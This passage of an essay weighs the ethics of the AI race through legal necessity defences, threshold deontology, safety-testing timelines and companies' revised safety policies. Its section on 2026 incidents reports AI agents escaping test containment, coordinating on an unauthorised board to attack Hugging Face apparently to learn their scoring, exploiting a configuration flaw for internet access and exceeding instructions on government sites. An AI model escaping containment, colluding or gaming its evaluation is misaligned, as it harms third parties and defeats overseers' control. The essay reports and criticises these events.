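where *w* is greater than 1. With 25 deaths on one side and ten on the other, the plant fails once *w* reaches 2.5.

The case of the nurse in Southaven shows why the extra weight seems right. A worker who takes a dangerous job has usually agreed to the danger and is paid for it, but the nurse never agreed to the pollution and cannot avoid breathing the air around her home. However, her exposure is a side effect of generating power, whereas the surgeon uses his patient's body to save the others. Most deontologists consider harm caused as a side effect a less serious wrong, so *w* should probably be lower for pollution than for killing someone deliberately.

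Threshold deontology goes further than a multiplier. It holds that moral rules bind until the harm of keeping them passes some high level, and that below that level, better overall results don't justify breaking them. For example, torturing an innocent person might be wrong if it would save two lives but permissible if it would save a thousand. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended this view in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989). In some versions the threshold is the same for every rule, while in others it rises with the seriousness of the wrong. The second version suits AI development better, since running a turbine without a permit is a much smaller wrong than torture and should need a smaller emergency to justify it.

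Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is a thousand lives, nobody can explain why 999 would not be enough. A threshold also has strange consequences. Suppose torturing someone would save 999 people in danger. A rescuer could put one more person in danger, reach the threshold, and then permissibly use torture to save all thousand.

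Moore answered that the threshold is vague, like the number of stones needed to make a heap. Nobody can give the exact number, but heaps clearly exist. Alexander thought this missed the point, because he wanted to know why a right that protects someone completely should give way at all once enough other people are in danger. A defender can reply that the right and the lives at stake always both count, and that the threshold is where the lives outweigh the right. This removes the sudden change, but it makes the view hard to distinguish from weighing harms with a large *w*.

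The objection is more troubling for a moral theory than for a working rule. Congress had to set a threshold somewhere, even though a plant that could emit 249 tons a year is hardly cleaner than one that could emit 250. It did so in 1977, long before anyone knew that an AI company would want to exceed it. A company that picks its own threshold after choosing a site has no such claim to fairness.

A threshold deontologist also has to apply the threshold to the number of deaths an act is expected to avert. A million deaths would pass almost any threshold, but in the example the plant averts only five expected deaths, or 25 on the most generous assumptions. A threshold deontologist who asked only whether the threatened harm was catastrophic would permit every act connected with the race. This problem doesn't arise in Moore's torture cases, because they assume that the act will save the lives.

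Recent votes offer some evidence on whether people consent to data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict their construction, by CNBC's count. Political Wire (November 2026), in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, reported that voters sided against the data centres almost everywhere. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B (November 2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Musk continued to expand in Southaven, according to Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*.

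These results make it hard for a developer to assume that a community would agree if asked. They are less useful as evidence of national opinion, since such measures probably reach the ballot mainly where people already object. The voters' complaints included utility bills and water use as well as air pollution. A local refusal also doesn't settle the matter, because a town might reject something the whole country badly needs. Governments sometimes override local owners to build roads and power lines, but they do it through a public procedure and pay for the land.

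Southaven's residents had weaker ways to give or refuse consent. Mississippi's elected governor, Tate Reeves, supported xAI, and a defender could say that he represents them. But the NAACP (2026) complained that officials held the permit hearing for the permanent plant on an election day, nearly three hours away from the people the plant would affect. The pollution also drifts into Tennessee, where nobody votes for Mississippi's officials. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that about 94 per cent of the Tennessee residents within five miles are Black.

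### Tiny chances of enormous harms

Replacing *H* with Δ*p* × *H* does not restrain anyone who makes *H* large enough. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took 10 million billion (10<sup>16</sup>) as a low estimate of the number of people who could live on Earth if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom was arguing for more work on preventing extinction, not proposing that anyone break rules. But if the imaginary company used his figure for *H*, its ten deaths would be justified if the plant lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in a quadrillion. Raising *w* from 1 to 1,000 would make no practical difference.

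Almost anyone could use this method to justify almost anything. If the company can justify running its turbines because American AI might prevent extinction, a saboteur can justify blowing them up because American AI might cause it. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks for the victim's wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

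One response is to ignore very small probabilities. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything less likely than about one in 10,000 as impossible, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which such a man does not worry about. This cutoff is as arbitrary as a moral threshold. It can also hide a serious danger, since 10,000 acts that each carry a one in 20,000 chance of disaster together carry a risk of about 39 per cent.

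Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that people who reject such bets also face problems. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a vastly better outcome. If they keep accepting such trades, they eventually prefer a tiny chance of something enormous to the certainty of something good. To avoid that conclusion, they have to refuse one of the trades, and it is hard to say which.

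Nobody can measure whether an unpermitted power plant would change the risk of extinction by one in a quadrillion, or even tell whether it would raise or lower the risk. Faster building might help a more careful country stay ahead, or it might leave everyone less time to make AI safe. If the evidence can't distinguish between those effects, multiplying a guess by 10<sup>16</sup> doesn't make it any better supported. A company may still gamble its own money on such a guess, but if it wants to make its neighbours breathe the exhaust, it should be able to give them evidence that the plant would help and a rough idea of how much.

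## Early release and the claim that there was no time

A hiker caught in a blizzard has no time to find a cabin's owner and ask permission to shelter there. The condition of imminence limits necessity to emergencies like hers, when ordinary procedures are too slow. For a frontier developer about to release a model, the ordinary procedure is safety testing, and the norm it would break by skipping the tests is usually its own promise. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would test their models before releasing them. Many developers have since published their own safety policies. These policies tend to include timetables for testing and conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

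### What testing involves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, help them carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. Each danger has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of threat.

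Before release, a model goes through up to five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. If the results leave doubt, experts and outside evaluators may investigate further, for example with laboratory studies.
3. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.
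4. If it has, staff add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and monitoring its users, and measure how well they work.
5. The group recommends for or against release, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

A short deadline harms steps 2 and 4 most. Automated tests are quick, but they measure only the dangers that somebody has thought of. OpenAI treats any single round of testing "as a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. If testers find a problem the day before a launch, nobody has time to fix it.

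Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would do 100 units of harm. If the flaw is there, each month of testing has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, and the developer fixes whatever the testers find.

| Testing before release | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One week | 8.4 |
| One month | 5 |
| Two months | 2.5 |
| Three months | 1.25 |
| Six months | 0.16 |

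The first month of testing averts 5 units of harm and the sixth averts only 0.16, so a developer can reasonably stop at some point, which depends on how much harm waiting does. If each month of delay did 1 unit of harm, the developer should test for about three months. To justify skipping even the first week, it would have to show that a week's delay would do at least 1.6 units of harm, about a sixth of the harm expected from releasing the model untested. These numbers are invented, but anyone who says there was no time to test is making a claim of this kind about how much harm delay would do.

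A defender of early release might answer that millions of users find flaws faster than a few testers, and that a company can correct a model running on its own servers. This is a good argument when a flaw causes small harms first, but it is weak for the dangers in OpenAI's framework, which includes only those whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company also can't take back a model once it has published the weights.

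### Shortened tests and late reports

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date set by its leaders, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A spokeswoman replied that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), had resigned within days of the launch. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over safety.

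In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people, described a longer decline in safety testing. The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer and more capable model. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that they also had fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks they found. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

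OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. This is a partly reasonable answer, because how much testing someone can do doesn't depend only on the number of days. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automation helps less with such discoveries, because someone has to suspect a danger before anyone can write a test for it.

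Developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April and published no safety report for it, saying that the model was not at the frontier.

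When a company publishes its test report after releasing a model, outsiders can't check the tests before people start using the model, even though the tests may have been done on time. Lack of time is also a weak explanation for the delay. A company that has finished its tests can publish a summary without holding up the release. If it hasn't finished them, releasing the model without a report conceals that.

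These companies said they had tested enough, or that the usual practice didn't apply. None of them pleaded necessity. The idea that competition left no time comes mainly from employees' accounts and from clauses in developers' safety policies.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, with information to support that claim. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

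Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, has changed more. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund traced how its exception for competitors grew from a footnote about a global catastrophe into the structure of the policy.

| Policy | When the developer may do less | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it | The emergency itself |
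| Anthropic, 2024 | When a rival has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic presses the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | When a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Whenever it lacks a clear lead and cannot be confident that its rivals are safe | The board and a separate trust approve the risk report if the decision rests partly on what rivals are doing |

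The 2023 clause is an argument from necessity written in advance. It names a grave and imminent danger and requires that breaking the rule would help avert it. In the 2024 version, "imminently" describes the rival's progress instead of the catastrophe, so Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards when no catastrophe was near.

OpenAI's clause has some of the same features, including a demand for evidence, but it doesn't require that lowering a safeguard would avert anything. OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's unguarded system would limit how much good OpenAI's own safeguards could do. A pharmacist might similarly stop checking prescriptions because the shop across the street sells the same pills to anyone. The checks do less good than they used to, but dropping them protects nobody. OpenAI's reason amounts to a claim that the rule has become less useful, which could justify changing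 the rule but isn't an argument from necessity.

An exception also weakens a promise. If OpenAI met all its conditions for lowering a safeguard, it could do so without breaking its commitment, and the public could complain only that the commitment had been too weak. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival does limit the damage, but how much depends on the rival. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still meet the requirement.

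Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the February 2026 version. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and that delay lasts as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that theirs are safe and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Elsewhere, the company promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

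Anthropic justified the change with an argument much like the one for racing. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

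It is better to rewrite a promise openly before a crisis than to break it secretly during one. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep. They pointed out that the old exception gave the company a reason to describe each increase in risk as small. The new policy also requires regular reports on the overall risk of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might follow its example.

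The revision also changed what Anthropic has to prove. Under the 2023 clause, it would have had to show an emergency each time it lowered its safeguards. Now the possibility of a reckless rival is a standing reason not to promise to wait. Anthropic can go ahead without breaking its policy even if no rival has acted recklessly, as long as it has no clear lead and can't be sure that its rivals are safe.

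Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", as Ulysses had his sailors do to him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. A commitment that a company can revise when a rival gets close is weaker than that, and employees or officials who thought it was binding have some reason to feel misled.

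### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are the best evidence on whether a leading developer can wait. In July, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), hundreds of agents escaped the environments meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

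The attack led to at least two lawsuits. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits allege in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that OpenAI didn't discover the attack until days after it happened. They are also suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Nagle (2026) reported in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that the nonprofits want to stop frontier development because of cyberattacks and catastrophic risks.

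California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). If California is right, OpenAI could have improved its containment before the test and can't claim to have been surprised. The attack also complicates the case for longer testing because it happened during a test, and more testing makes people safer only if the developer can contain what it is testing.

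On 7 August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It said Astra had not been involved in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

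OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly a fifth to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

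In September a research model exploited a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

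OpenAI used the time to change how it trains and reviews models. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The pauses didn't remove every weakness, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, in October found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

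The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. They are hard to reconcile with the view Semafor attributes to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. They also make it harder to believe that OpenAI could not have delayed o3 by a few more weeks in 2025 for fuller tests.

But the evidence is limited because OpenAI stopped after its own systems had failed, when lawmakers were pressing the whole industry to slow down and other companies' leaders were calling for the same. A company acting alone in a calmer year might have lost more by waiting. A 25-day delay is also weak evidence about the effects of a year-long one, which is closer to what some of the promises Anthropic abandoned might have required.

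### Deadlines and imminent harm

Suppose a developer has announced a launch for Tuesday and its testers ask for three more weeks. The developer chose the date and can change it, though it may well feel that it has no time. If it waits, some customers may go to a competitor and investors may be annoyed. Those losses are real, but they fall on the company, and the people exposed to a badly tested model have no reason to bear a risk so that the company can avoid them. The launch of GPT-4o looks like a case of this kind, since nobody has shown that waiting until June would have put anyone in danger.

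A rival's launch is a little different because the developer doesn't control the date, but it still doesn't make harm to the public imminent. To argue that a competitor's lead is dangerous, the developer has to show that the competitor is worse in some way that matters and that a few weeks would affect which of them prevails. Much of the pressure to release early also comes from developers' own decisions to compete on speed.

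Some emergencies would leave too little time for full testing. For example, criminals might be shutting down hospitals through a flaw in the hospitals' software that a new model could find and repair overnight. Suppose the model's developer has promised two months of tests before any release. People may die if it waits, so it has a good argument for letting the hospitals use the model at once, but not for putting the model in a public app the next morning. The developer could help the hospitals while it finished the tests by restricting access to trusted users, which is a standard safeguard.

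### Acting now against a later harm

A better reply for racers is that an act can be urgent even when the harm is far off. If a man has swallowed a poison that will kill him in a week, and the only antidote must be taken within an hour, he is justified in breaking into a closed pharmacy to get it, even though his death is seven days away. The urgency depends on how long he has left to prevent the harm. The Model Penal Code's rule on self-defence similarly requires force to be "immediately necessary", but does not require the attack to be about to begin. The judges in the Danube case made a similar allowance for distant harms that are certain.

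AI could produce such a case. Suppose scientists have found a dangerous flu strain that will almost certainly spread next winter, and factories need six months to make a vaccine. A model that could design the vaccine would be needed by June, although nobody would fall ill until December. If proper tests would last until August and no other method would work, the developer could plead necessity for letting vaccine scientists use the model early.

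Most arguments about the AI race differ from this one because they have no deadline like the hour or June. The poisoned man loses everything if he is a minute late, whereas a developer that releases a model three weeks late usually has a slightly smaller lead than it would have had. When the harm from delay builds up gradually, the developer has to compare the harm done by another week of waiting with the harm averted by another week of testing, as in the earlier table. Early in the process, the testing will usually be worth more.

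The racer's argument also depends on a chain of four predictions: early release will bring in more money or data, this will lengthen the developer's lead, the lead will last until it matters, and it will then prevent a catastrophe. If each prediction has a 70 per cent chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance that all four come true is about 24 per cent. That might still be worth acting on, since the catastrophe could be enormous, but it is far below the near certainty in the poison and flu cases.

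A developer could also repeat the argument at every release. If it skips the tests this spring because its lead might be decisive in three years, it can give the same reason in the autumn and again the following spring, and never test anything. Someone who has only one chance can use the argument only once. A developer that expects the same pressure every few months has time to look for a lasting solution, such as hiring more testers, starting the tests earlier in training or seeking agreement with its rivals on a waiting period before release.

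## Emergencies that the rule-breaker helped to create

A developer that blames the AI race for its shortcuts is usually contributing to that race. Most versions of the necessity defence are harder for someone to use if they helped to cause the emergency. Otherwise a person could create an emergency to do something the law forbids, and everyone would have less reason to be careful. The victim can also fairly complain that the emergency was avoidable. A farmer might accept losing a field to save a town from a fire started by lightning, but reasonably object if somebody had started the fire through carelessness.

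A person who starts a fire that threatens a town may still be the one best placed to help save the town. If the law punishes him for helping, he may drive away instead.

### Three rules applied to a forest fire

Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, imagines a driver whose camper van has a defective muffler that starts a forest fire. The fire threatens a town, so the driver burns somebody's field as a firebreak. The town survives, and a prosecutor charges him with arson for burning the field.

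The rule for states is the strictest. A state that has contributed to the emergency can't plead necessity, although international lawyers generally take this to mean a substantial contribution. If the same rule applied to people, the driver would lose his defence however well he had looked after his van. Being so strict with governments guards against abuse. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, calls the plea notoriously open to it, and notes that international law has no reliable equivalent of the legislatures and courts that control the plea within a country. The rule is still hard to apply. After Argentina's financial crisis at the turn of the century, one panel of arbitrators found that the government had contributed too much to plead necessity, while another accepted the plea.

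In California the defendant must prove that he "did not substantially contribute to the emergency". The Judicial Council of California's instruction doesn't mention fault, so read literally, it would deny the driver the defense even if the muffler had failed without warning. Robinson objected to similar rules in other states because a blameless driver deserves no more punishment than a passer-by who sets the same firebreak. Judges might add a fault requirement themselves, but he thought a statute was poor if judges had to rewrite it.

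The Model Penal Code takes a middle course, under which a driver who negligently or recklessly caused the emergency loses the defence only against charges that require no more than that degree of carelessness.

Robinson raised three objections to this. It isn't clear what the driver must have been careless about: the muffler, the sparks, the forest fire, the danger to the town or the need to burn the field. The code also mentions only recklessness and negligence, so someone who starts a forest fire on purpose seems to keep the whole defence. Finally, the rule assumes that each offence requires a single degree of fault, but under other parts of the code, one offence can require different degrees for its different parts. For example, it can require someone to have started a fire deliberately but to have been only reckless about endangering someone.

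His own proposal is to judge the two acts separately. Burning the field is justified whoever started the fire, but the driver may be liable for what he did earlier, depending on what he intended, knew or should have foreseen about the field at the time. In the table, the charge in the first three columns is for burning the field, though the driver might also be liable for the forest fire.

| How the forest fire started | Rule for states, if applied to a person | California, read literally | Model Penal Code | Robinson's proposal |
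|---|---|---|---|---|
| The muffler failed without warning | No defence | No defence | Full defence | No liability for the field |
| The driver should have noticed the fault | No defence | No defence | Defence to deliberate arson, but not to negligent burning | Liable for negligently causing the loss of the field, if he should have foreseen it |
| He knew about the fault and drove anyway | No defence | No defence | Defence to deliberate arson, but not to reckless or negligent burning | Liable for recklessly causing the loss, if he knew the field might have to burn |
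| He started the fire so that he could burn an enemy's field | No defence | No defence | Apparently a full defence | Liable for deliberately causing the loss |

Robinson's proposal has practical advantages. If the driver had no justification, the owner of the field could lawfully stop him from burning it, even with the town in danger. Someone who had not caused the danger could still lawfully burn the same field, so two people doing the same thing would have different legal rights. Under the proposal both may burn it, and the driver has an extra incentive to, because he may also be liable for the town if it burns.

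Legal theorists have mostly agreed with Robinson. According to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, most of them would grant the defence and punish the earlier conduct, whereas the law mainly refuses the defence to people with "unclean hands". Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, also wants to judge a person's guilt separately at each stage, but thinks the Model Penal Code is already close to the right answer. A drawback of Robinson's version is that someone has to prove what the driver was thinking before the fire, and he admitted that such questions of proof were troublesome.

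### What the rules would mean for a developer

Suppose a frontier developer skips a safety test because a rival is about to release a model. If the developer's own releases helped start the race, it could not plead necessity under the rule for states, and probably not under California's. Under the Model Penal Code, it could plead necessity to a deliberate offence as long as it had only been careless in speeding up the race. Robinson would ask whether skipping the test was the lesser evil at the time, and what the developer expected when it entered the race.

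Another of his examples fits the second question well. A mechanic knows that her car's accelerator has been sticking and might jam at full throttle. She goes for a drive anyway, reasoning that she is unlikely to need to stop suddenly on a straight, open road. The accelerator jams, and she hits a line of schoolchildren crossing the road, killing four. She could not avoid them once the accelerator jammed, but she could have stayed at home. A company that says competition now leaves it no choice is in the same position if it knew when it started that this would happen.

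Under Robinson's test, the mechanic is liable for the deaths only if she foresaw, or should have foreseen, that kind of harm. This helps developers, because a founder who expected a race may have had no reason to foresee that the company would copy pirated books or run turbines without permits. Pressure to shorten safety tests was easier to foresee, since that is the best-known danger of racing.

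### Founding a company to make the race safer

Starting an AI company is normally lawful. But a founder who thinks the technology could kill a great many people may still be breaking the moral rule against exposing others to serious risks without their consent, and so needs a justification. The usual justification is that the technology is coming anyway and the new company will handle it better.

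OpenAI's founders put this argument to one another before the company existed. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of messages mostly from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, includes one Sam Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world.

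The founders also planned precautions. In June Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI has published. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped the new group would be neutral, work with others and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

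Anthropic makes a similar case. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) quotes Anthropic's mission as ensuring that transformative AI "helps people and society flourish", which the company pursues "by building frontier systems". Anthropic has called its position a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers that care about safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others that care less.

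In its best form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whether or not we take part.
2. The outcome depends heavily on how careful the leading developers are.
3. We would be more careful than the developers who would otherwise lead.
4. We have a realistic chance of leading, or of improving how the leaders behave.
5. Taking part would do more good than the harm we would cause by adding to the race.

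The fourth step doesn't require the company to win. A developer with frontier models can do safety research on them, set an example that its rivals' customers and employees expect those companies to follow, and give lawmakers evidence that a precaution is affordable. These benefits are the most persuasive part of the case, because they could reduce the risk no matter who finishes first.

Founders also had other options. They could have joined somebody else's project to improve it, though one reader who commented on the emails saw little sign that people like Musk had seriously considered this. They could also have paid for independent research or campaigned for regulation. A defender can answer that outsiders have less influence and no access to the best models. That may well be true, but it is at least as much a reason for some careful people to work at the existing companies as it is a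 reason to start another.

### "If we do not, someone worse will"

The most popular short version of the argument relies on replaceability, the idea that refusing to do something makes no difference because someone else would do it.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this idea in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his cases, a scientist is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons and knows that another scientist will take it if he refuses. Glover took the excuse seriously. If the replacement would do the same work, the direct results are the same either way, so an objection has to rest on something else, such as the effect of a refusal on other people.

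An engineer deciding whether to join an AI company is in much the same position as that scientist. If she turns the job down, the company will hire the next candidate, so her effect is only the difference between the two. If she is slightly better at making models more capable, she speeds the company up slightly. If she would also report a dangerous result that the next candidate would hide, joining may do considerable good.

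Founding a company is different because it adds a competitor. In Altman's email, Google was the one that would otherwise build AI, and it didn't stop when OpenAI opened. OpenAI could have replaced another competitor only if its staff and money would otherwise have gone to a similar project. Some of the staff would no doubt have gone to Google. In Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman warns that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. His warning supports the defence a little, since people who would have done similar work anyway add less to the race. It also suggests that the two companies were bidding against each other for researchers very early on.

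The claim that a competitor would be worse also needs evidence. Musk thought a victory for DeepMind would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Brockman, had a similar worry about him. In an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they told him that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Each of these fears may have been reasonable. But if every founder believes he is safer than the others, most of them must be wrong, and all of them still have a reason to start a company.

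### Developers who cite one another

OpenAI had started as a counterweight to Google. By 2023, when Musk launched xAI, there were three new companies, including Anthropic, and each could point to a rival as less trustworthy. Another reader of the emails argued that the founders had greatly intensified a race in which DeepMind previously had no real competitor.

Bradley and Saad discuss this kind of reasoning about a different wrong, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that have moral interests. They imagine a company called OpenMind that builds a digital copy of a human brain, named Emma, and harms her while trying to make her safe. OpenMind might say that treating her well would let less ethical rivals overtake it. Bradley and Saad call that rationale "perversely self-fulfilling", because if every company acted on it, they would create the competition each fears, and the pressure would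 ease if they all rejected it. They add that the front runner has a special burden to avoid contributing to the race.

The objection applies just as well to founding a company or shortening a test. It doesn't refute the argument, and Bradley and Saad admit that the ethics of technological races are difficult. A single company can't make its rivals hold back, and if they will race whatever it does, their behaviour is part of its situation. But a company or country that treats its rivals' speed as fixed will usually underestimate the harm it causes.

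This can be put as a formula. Let *q* be the chance that a new company builds the decisive system instead of a less careful rival, and *d* the amount by which this would lower the risk of disaster. Let *t* be the number of years by which the company's entry brings powerful AI forward, and *k* the risk added by each year of lost preparation. Entering the race lowers the overall risk only if

*q* × *d* > *k* × *t*

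Suppose the company has a 10 per cent chance of being first, and would then cut the risk of disaster from 20 to 10 per cent. On average, that lowers the risk by one percentage point. If each lost year adds two points, the benefit is cancelled if the company's entry brings powerful AI forward by six months. Its founders might estimate that their own work will bring powerful AI forward by only three months, which adds half a point, and conclude that they should go ahead. But if rivals respond by hurrying too, and this brings the date forward by another six months, the total increase is one and a half points and the company has made a disaster more likely.

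These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the safety research a careful company might do and the good example it might set. If those lowered the risk by a further percentage point, the company would do good even with the nine-month acceleration. The rivals' response still belongs in the calculation, because the company provoked it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

The founders' motives came up in federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of breaking a promise to keep the organization a nonprofit, and Altman accused Musk of trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company.

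Both sides said they wanted to develop AGI safely for everyone's benefit, and each said the other wanted control. Musk testified that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" and that he wanted a "counterpoint" to it, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He said he could have started OpenAI as an ordinary company but chose a nonprofit "for the public good". Brockman testified that the mission had always been his main goal, and recalled Musk saying that "people needed to know he was in charge".

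Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified on 4 May as an expert witness for Musk, at $5,000 an hour. He had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. He told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead, and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

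Russell's testimony supports both sides of the argument about founding an AI company. If the first company to AGI gains so much, it matters which company that is, and a careful person has a reason to compete. But the same prize makes every competitor hurry, so one more company adds to the danger. Russell described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", which would affect a company founded for the sake of safety as much as any other.

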